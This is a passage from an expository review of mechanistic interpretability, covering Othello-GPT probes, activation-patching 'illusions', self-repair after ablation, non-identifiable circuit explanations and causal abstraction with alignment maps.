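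*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reached a similar view by fitting decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no tests, to the neurons' activity. Many neurons followed compact rules, and intervening on them changed the network's predictions as expected, but some of the network's computation was more distributed. Neither study rules out a short general algorithm working alongside the rules. It is also unclear what such an algorithm would look like in a transformer. One reader of the 2024 report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks.

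The network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves, either. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where the probes read every square correctly with the earliest layer where all the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The board still mattered in those positions, because editing it left an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, some of which use simpler cues.

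Whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" depends on what the phrase means. The edits are strong evidence that it keeps track of the state of each square and uses this to choose moves, even on impossible boards. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that the directions for different squares and owners are related, and uses similar edits to test the structure they share. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board's layout from seven kinds of language model trained on the game, although this is not evidence that the models use it. But Li and colleagues defined a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the training data. For Othello, that process is a few rules applied repeatedly, and nobody has found those rules in the network in that form; it works out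 the board by many shortcuts instead.

### A patch that opens a new route

The Othello edits changed the predictions in detail, move by move, which makes a coincidence unlikely. When an experimenter searches for a direction that produces one desired change, success is easier to come by. Makelov and colleagues show why with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden values:

a = x, b = 0, c = x, output = c + 2b

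The output equals x, and the information travels through c. The output ignores a. It would respond to b, but b is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1 and replaces the component of (a, b) along v = (1, 1)/√2 with its value from a run on x′ = 5. That component is 1/√2 in the original run, where (a, b) is (1, 0), and 5/√2 in the other run, where (a, b) is (5, 0). The patch therefore adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2), to (a, b). So a becomes 3, b becomes 2, and c stays at 1. The output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried x.

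| Patched from x′ = 5 into x = 1 | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b, completely | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 in (a, b) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The direction combines a, which varies with the input but has no effect, with b, which has an effect but never varies. Patching along it uses the variation in a to change b, as two rows of the table show. Swapping a and b completely has no effect, which would be odd if part of them carried the answer. The patch also sets b to 2, a value it doesn't take on any input.

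Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should supply "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this, which involves a signal for which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that would make the model answer "John" when patched from a sentence with the names in the other order. They searched both in the hidden units of one feed-forward step and in the residual stream just after it.

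The feed-forward step has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the three attention heads most responsible for copying the name do not read. They measured the log of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, which averages 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. In the table, 100% means that a patch removed this preference, and more than 100% means that the patch reversed it.

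| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward step | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the step's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

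The feed-forward direction behaves like (1, 1)/√2 in the small network. Removing its ignored part eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole step slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Everything the model adds at that token goes through the residual stream, so information there cannot bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the feed-forward step after replacing its weights with random ones, which meant the step could not have learned anything about names.

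They found a similar effect with facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, patching one direction could make the model name another landmark's city, although patching the whole feed-forward step had a negligible effect. This may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing a layer's weights even when other tests suggest the fact isn't stored in that layer.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label, partly because the check for an illusion can classify a genuine route as one. They apply the check to c in the small network by removing the part of c's direction that has no effect on the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

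That figure depends on the direction's length, because removing part of a direction shortens it and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version. Restoring it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, and c passes. But the false route passes too, because the output depends on the hidden values only through 2b + c, and trimming either direction leaves that same combination. Whether or not the length is restored, the check can't distinguish the real route from the false one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because one could redescribe the hidden values so that the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a redescription would have to mix the activations of different components.

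Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The patch on the feed-forward step changed only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They note that a preference can shrink by half without changing the answer, for example if a name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that removes nearly half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues have the stronger case on the experiments with facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted that way may simply force one particular answer.

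The two groups disagree about the word "illusion", but neither thinks that GPT-2 normally uses the feed-forward step to track the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, their patches in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, while those in the feed-forward step changed 4%. A researcher who had seen only the 46.7% figure might well have thought that GPT-2 normally uses the step this way, but could have found the mistake by patching the whole step.

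### When other parts compensate

An intervention can also fail to change anything even though the component was doing a job. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y that depends on an input u in two ways:

y = x + f, where x = u, and f is 0 if x = u and u otherwise

If u is 3, then x is 3, f is 0 and y is 3. If an experimenter ablates x by setting it to 0, f becomes 3 and y is still 3, even though x had been producing the whole output.

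"The Hydra Effect" reports something close to this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and ablated one layer's attention or feed-forward step at a time. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much each of the other layers added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. When they removed the attention step in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more. They named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off, but the more general term is self-repair.

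Some of the recovery came from late feed-forward steps, which tend to lower the score of the model's preferred word. They lowered it less when an earlier attention step was no longer raising it. Together, the two responses made up for about 70% of the loss in the middle layers. If a component there had been adding 10 points to the score, an experimenter who ablated it would see a drop of only about 3 and might conclude that it hardly mattered.

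This model developed such backup without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce backup. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails, but they did not test this.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers also counteract each other in ordinary runs. In five of seven families of language model, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer just added to the residual stream. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training went on. Scaling up one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the contribution altogether, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction the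 missing contribution would have, most strongly in the early layers.

This may be why steering often takes a large push. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering needed up to ten times the highest value a direction normally reaches. In their own experiments, the next layer's resistance began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's contribution. They did not test the explanation directly. If it is right, a weak push may fail even along a direction the network uses, and a push strong enough to succeed may do so only by putting the network in a state it never normally enters, like b = 2 in the small example.

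An ablation that doesn't change the output is therefore poor evidence that the component was doing nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the problem to networks having several routes that can each produce the same behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions. One such intervention is to ablate a component while holding all later ones at their values from the ordinary run, so that they cannot compensate. In McGrath and colleagues' example, holding f at 0 while setting x to 0 makes y fall from 3 to 0, which shows how much x had been contributing. But this method measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so a component that acts only through later ones would still appear to do nothing.

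## Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if an explanation of a network correctly predicts the result of every probe and intervention an experimenter tries, another explanation may predict them equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests, ignoring differences in labelling such as how the units are numbered.

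A lack of identifiability differs from noisy measurement because more data of the same kind doesn't fix it. The unit trained on wolves in snow could end up with either of two pairs of weights, which gave the same outputs on every training photograph. Suppose an analyst can't read the weights and has to infer them from those outputs. If the recordings were noisy, more photographs of the same kind would give a better estimate of the sum of the weights, but no number of them would show which weight was larger. The analyst could learn that from one photograph of a husky in snow.

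### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied how often explanations of networks are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Then they tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

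The circuit-first strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. The researchers ran every possible circuit with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation sets a cutoff for each neuron, so that activations on one side count as 1 and those on the other as 0. It passes if each gate, given the 0s and 1s from the previous layer, always produces the value assigned to its own neuron. The circuits averaged 535.8 passing interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

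The algorithm-first strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it inside the network. The test is to make an interchange intervention on some neurons and a matching change in the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both passed. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to neurons with an IIA of 100%, excluding matches that were narrower versions of others.

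### What the rivals disagree about

For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer, P and Q. The listed cutoffs imply that both neurons become less active as more inputs are on:

| Inputs that are on | Activation of P | Activation of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
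| One | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| Both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

A logic gate has only two values, so an analyst has to group the middle level with one of the others. If P's cutoff is −0.003, P is on unless both inputs are on, and it appears to detect "not both". If the cutoff is 0.321, P is on only when both inputs are off, and it appears to detect "neither". Q allows the same choice. Two of the 24 interpretations are:

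| P detects | Q detects | Neuron in the second layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| not both | neither | off only if P is on and Q is off | the reverse of that neuron |
| neither | not both | off only if Q is on and P is off | the reverse of that neuron |

(The circuit has another neuron in its second layer, which the output gate ignores in both of these interpretations.)

When exactly one input is on, "not both" is true and "neither" is false. The second-layer neuron is then off and the output is 1. For any other input, the second-layer neuron is on and the output is 0. Both rows of the table therefore describe a correct circuit for XOR, but they contradict each other about what P is for.

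An intervention could distinguish the two interpretations of P. Suppose both inputs are off, and an experimenter gives P the activation it has when one input is on. If P detects "not both", it counts as on before and after the change, so the output should stay at 0. If P detects "neither", it switches from on to off, and the output should become 1. Both interpretations pass the circuit-first test because it never includes a change like this.

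Interchange interventions also did not settle which neuron in the same network should be assigned "at least one input is on". The algorithm "at least one input is on, and not both" passed the tests with "not both" assigned to one neuron and "at least one" to either of two others.

The totals overstate the disagreement. Four formulas passed the interchange test in this network. One was "at least one, and not both" and another was "not (both or neither)", which is the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate steps. The other two repeat a condition unnecessarily. Part of the conflict over P also comes from requiring each interpretation to be a logic gate, since "P falls as more inputs are on" would be true under both. But removing every trivial variant would still leave rival explanations that locate the same step in different neurons.

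### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Longer training didn't solve the problem, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

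When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once from the same two inputs, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but didn't fall noticeably after that. They had expected a network with more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity to support alternative explanations. A language model performs far more tasks than these networks but also has far more components, and the experiments can't show which difference has the stronger effect on the number of explanations at that scale.

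They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had too many circuits to enumerate, so they enumerated only those in its last few layers and found 3,209 that reproduced those layers' output. Any perfect circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that the problem can occur in a network trained on real images, but it is weak evidence about larger networks, because the part they enumerated was about as small as the XOR network.

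### Two sources of ambiguity

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general account of when a unique explanation exists. It treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering questions about a network. A researcher has to declare which questions matter, which explanations are candidates, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of a candidate e is then

L(e) = the average, over the declared questions q, of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer that e gives)

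where D is the chosen measure of error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, again allowing for harmless relabelling. IIA is a special case. The questions are interchange interventions, the candidates are ways of matching an algorithm to the network, and each answer is simply right or wrong, so IIA equals 1 − L. Changing the questions or the candidates can therefore make an explanation unique, or stop it from being unique, without any change to the network.

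The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Each of the four candidate circuits treats any node it leaves out as fixed at 0.

| | Right without intervention? | Output if X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output if X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither node | only when X = 0 | 0 | 0 |
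| Circuit with A | always | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B | always | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | always | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits reproduce the network's output for every X. Only the circuit with both nodes, A and B, also matches what the network does when a researcher sets A or B by hand.

The paper uses "overdetermination" for cases where the network really does contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Self-repair after an ablation is a related difficulty. Underspecification occurs when there is too little evidence to choose between explanations that would predict different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a probe could be detecting either truth or something that accompanies truth in its training examples. The paper recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the possible explanations, for example by limiting the size of a probe, and addressing overdetermination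 by investigating further, usually with more targeted interventions.

This division is useful but oversimplified, because new questions can help with both problems. In the game with allies and rivals, restricting the candidates to linear probes did not settle whether a probe was detecting the true bit or the prescribed answer, but adding conversations with rivals did. The paper proves that adding questions can shrink the set of perfect candidates but never enlarge it, as long as at least one candidate answers every question perfectly. Restricting the candidates is riskier because it may exclude the right one, and the paper recommends that researchers report the restriction as an assumption. If several explanations remain, researchers should report the whole set. In the example without interventions, that means reporting that "either pathway is enough".

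### A circuit in a language model

Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, so the evidence there is less direct. In the most studied case, GPT-2 Small reads a sentence about Mary and John and has to name the person John gives something to. The model gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some heads detect that John's name has appeared twice, S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining one to the output.

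Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by whether it performed like the full model (faithfulness), whether it included everything the model used (completeness), and whether it contained anything unnecessary (minimality). They reported that these criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it. None of the criteria rules out a second circuit that does equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers in this field, including Wang and colleagues, still write about discovering "the circuit".

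Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put this circuit and five others through stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

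Two circuits that programmers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests, but the indirect-object circuit failed them all. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections without making it less faithful, so the published circuit and a trimmed version fit the model about equally well.

The circuit is still far from arbitrary. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even ones as large as 90% of the model, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. The tests are also demanding, and no circuit that researchers had found in a trained model passed all of them. The damage figures need some caution, because when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with ones from an altered sentence, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. That pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead.

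### Unstable circuits and interchangeable ones

Automatic searches find different circuits when researchers change the data or the settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the size of these differences. They first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small for each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its average. When they used a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

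They then resampled the data 100 times and repeated the search, using three models and three tasks. They measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. The similarity averaged 0.561, where 1 would mean that the search always found the same circuit. They suggest 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

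Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. For the indirect-object task in a small Llama model, two settings gave circuits that shared only one connection out of 14. But neither circuit reproduced the model's answer on more than about a third of the inputs, so both were poor explanations. A task about dates gives a better example of rival explanations. The model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. One circuit had 28 connections and another had 10, and they shared three. Each disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs.

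Such differences may arise because several circuits are equally good, because there is too little data, or because the approximations are crude. Méloux and colleagues stress in this study that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each model read a sequence of six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words of the sequence again, and had to predict the sixth. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a control set drawn from all four. They ran three searches for each model and set of words, which produced 75 circuits.

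In the largest model, circuits for the same band were hardly more alike than circuits for different bands, with average similarities of 0.39 and 0.37. The low similarity between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. The search selected some connections for only one band. Adding these to the connections common to all five sets raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band, but also by 73 points on the others. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three sets did essentially as well as the full circuits.

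To make sure their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

The study also identifies a testing practice that can make a weak circuit look almost complete. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each of its components, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets was 85 percentage points higher under this practice than in a test that kept only those connections.

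Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are interchangeable samples of one mechanism, and their evidence on performance is strong. They also swapped activations between runs on different bands, at the position where the model predicts the next word. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. This shows that the answer no longer depends on the band in its form by that point, although the steps leading up to it could still differ. The study didn't look for differences between word positions or inside individual components.

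They did not test the indirect-object task, but they cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues that did. It found that the circuits for individual sentences fall into families that depend on the sentence's template. The same name-mover head could carry different signals in different templates while still copying the name. So a description of the head's general role may hold across sentences even when a description of the particular states it reads does not.

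### Whether a single explanation is needed

Some researchers would accept several explanations of a network as long as each one helps people predict and control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare it with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

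The comparison holds only when the rival explanations lead to the same predictions for every intervention anyone plans to make. In the network with nodes A and B, someone who thinks the circuit consists of A alone will expect the behaviour to stop when A is disabled, but it won't. A developer trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model could make the same mistake. Predicting behaviour on ordinary inputs may not require a unique explanation, but a developer who wants to control the model needs one that has been right about the relevant interventions.

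Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation, which would rule out the XOR formulas that repeat a condition. However, Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could reduce their candidates to one, and they doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. With A and B, simplicity gives the wrong answer. The smallest circuits that reproduce the output have one node each and differ only in name, but only the circuit with both nodes predicts the interventions. It is safer to use simplicity to choose between explanations that have already passed a wide range of tests.

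A third possibility is that many rival explanations are the same explanation at a higher level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It also presents a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

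Their method makes an altered copy of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. It then checks whether each model's internal states are closer to those of its own copy or to those of the other model. Closeness means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of states into the other. If the two models work in the same way, each should be closer to its own copy only about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, and if the copy is closer s times in n rounds, the score is

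1 − |s/n − 1|

With 20 rounds, there are 40 comparisons. The score is 1 if the copy is closer in 20 of them and 0 if it is closer in all 40.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six algorithms they had written to check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, with different weights and architectures. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected small differences between algorithms as well as large ones.

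On the indirect-object task, scores for GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 across families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. It is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms, because the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could affect how similar their states are. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so a mistake in an earlier search for the circuit could affect the score.

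Two explanations of a network can be equivalent at this level and still differ on what one of its states is for. The two interpretations of P and Q describe the same algorithm, which works out "not both" and "neither" and then combines them, but they differ on whether P detects "not both" or "neither".

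## Which mappings from network to algorithm should count

When we call P a "not both" detector, we match a neuron with a step in an algorithm. In the XOR network, each match was a simple cutoff on one neuron's activation. Researchers who study larger networks allow more complicated matches, and they have to decide how complicated a match can be and still be informative about the network. Philosophers faced this problem decades earlier when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

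### A rock that runs any program

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A rock's surroundings keep affecting it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Over seven one-minute stages from 12:00 to 12:07, it therefore goes through seven different states, s₁ to s₇. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. If A stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. Grouping the rock's states differently would match any other sequence of seven automaton states.

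In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of a 1990 lecture, Searle (2002) similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. But he sees a deeper problem in that an observer has to assign the 0s and 1s, which are not physical features like mass.

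Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock on one occasion. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have behaved correctly in cases that didn't arise. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't include. The automaton may also have rules for states C and D, which it never reached in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

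Chalmers then shows that an object can meet these demands with just a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably steps through a series of states, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, successive clock readings stand for the automaton's run from its first state. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run from some state that the first run missed, and so on until the runs include every state. Each combination of clock reading and dial setting then leads reliably to one that stands for the right next state. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

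His eventual answer, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, is to require the parts to match as well. The automaton's state must consist of several components, the object must have a separate part for each one, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. A memory of ten bits has 1,024 possible states, and Putnam's method could assign physical states to them one at a time. The stricter rule requires ten separate parts of the rock that each hold one bit and influence one another in the right way, which are much harder to find.

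### Matching interventions

Networks suit Chalmers's standard well, because they come in parts and an experimenter can set any part to any value. The theory of causal abstraction turns the standard into a test. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The analyst assigns every variable its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a rule for converting the group's activations into the variable's value. Some units may be left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every matching pair of interventions,

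translation of (the network's run with its intervention) = the algorithm's run with the matching intervention

Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also agree on ordinary runs. The assignment of variables to separate groups shows where the network represents each variable. Agreement under interventions does not show this by itself, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

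Geiger and colleagues give a small example, using the task of judging whether two pairs are alike. The input is four binary digits. The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first two digits match, B₂ to 1 if the last two match, and the answer C to 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Each step is an XNOR gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs are the same. The network's first hidden layer computes

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
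H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If a pair matches, both of its units are 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1. Writing S₁ for H₁ + H₂ and S₂ for H₃ + H₄, the remaining layers compute

Y = max(0, |S₁ − S₂| − 0.99(S₁ + S₂))

which is 0 if the pairs are alike and 0.01 if they aren't. The analyst assigns H₁ and H₂ to B₁, with the rule that B₁ is 1 when they are equal, and treats H₃ and H₄ in the same way for B₂. C is 1 when Y is 0.

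An interchange intervention tests this assignment. The network runs on 1, 1, 1, 0, but with the values of H₃ and H₄ taken from its run on 0, 0, 1, 1. The matching step in the algorithm replaces B₂ with its value from the algorithm's run on 0, 0, 1, 1.

| Run | H₁, H₂ | H₃, H₄ | Y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
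| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| The first, with the last pair's state from the second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 ways to choose an input to run and an input to copy from. Swapping H₃ and H₄ together gives the algorithm's answer in all 256 cases, an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The test can also expose a wrong assignment. If an analyst had assigned B₂ to H₃ alone, swapping H₃ would give the algorithm's answer in only 176 cases, or 69%, because H₃ is 0 both for a matching pair and for the pair 0, 1.

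### Alignment maps

A network that learns this task by training is less tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that no assignment of variables to groups of units worked in such a network, but that one did work after a rotation of a layer's activations. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a function φ that re-expresses a layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers and can be reversed. To swap a variable, the experimenter applies φ to the states from both runs, copies the entries assigned to the variable from one list to the other, and converts the result back:

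h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's entries taken from φ(h′))

Patching a single direction, as in the experiments on GPT-2, is the case where φ is a rotation and the experimenter copies one entry. A method called distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's.

The kind of φ an analyst allows depends on how they think networks store information. Using no φ assumes that each variable has its own units. Allowing only rotations and similar linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode information in directions or in subspaces spanned by several directions. An analyst who makes neither assumption can allow any reversible function.

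A second circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows the risk of allowing too many mappings. It has two internal bits, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes in one step from all four digits and copies to the output. D₁ affects nothing later in the circuit. But we can translate these bits into B₁, which equals D₁, and B₂, which is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The translation is reversible, because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal.

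On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. Suppose an experimenter replaces B₁ with the value 0, taken from an input whose first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should be 1. Converting B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 0 back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, and the circuit outputs 1. Every other swap also works, so the IIA is 100%, even though the circuit has no separate step for the second pair and doesn't use its step for the first. This happens because the translation makes a change to B₁ also change D₂, which is the answer. No rotation of D₁ and D₂ can do the same.

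### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task passes every possible interchange intervention on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
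- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision.

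The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because a layer loses no information, its activations identify the input, so the map can turn them into a number unique to that input. It can put this number in every entry of its list, since a real number can have unlimited digits. Suppose the list has two entries, one assigned to a variable and one spare, and two inputs have the numbers 37 and 52. The map turns their states into (37, 37) and (52, 52). The first entry is enough to work out the variable's value, because it identifies the whole input.

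Copying the variable from the second run into the first gives (52, 37). No ordinary run produces that combination, so the builder of the map can choose which activations it converts back to. The builder works out the algorithm's answer when the variable comes from input 52 and everything else from input 37, then picks activations that make the network give that answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Tiny changes to these activations leave the answer the same, so there are enough of them to give every combination different activations.

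As with the rock, the computation happens in building the map. Whoever builds it has to run the algorithm on every combination of inputs, while the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Chalmers's two requirements don't prevent this, because the map supplies both the parts and the right response to every swap. Requiring the parts to be the network's own units would prevent it, but would also rule out the trained network in which Geiger and colleagues needed only a rotation.

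### What a trained map can do

A map that relies on numbers with unlimited digits might not matter in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small reversible networks as alignment maps and tested them on swaps that were not in the training data.

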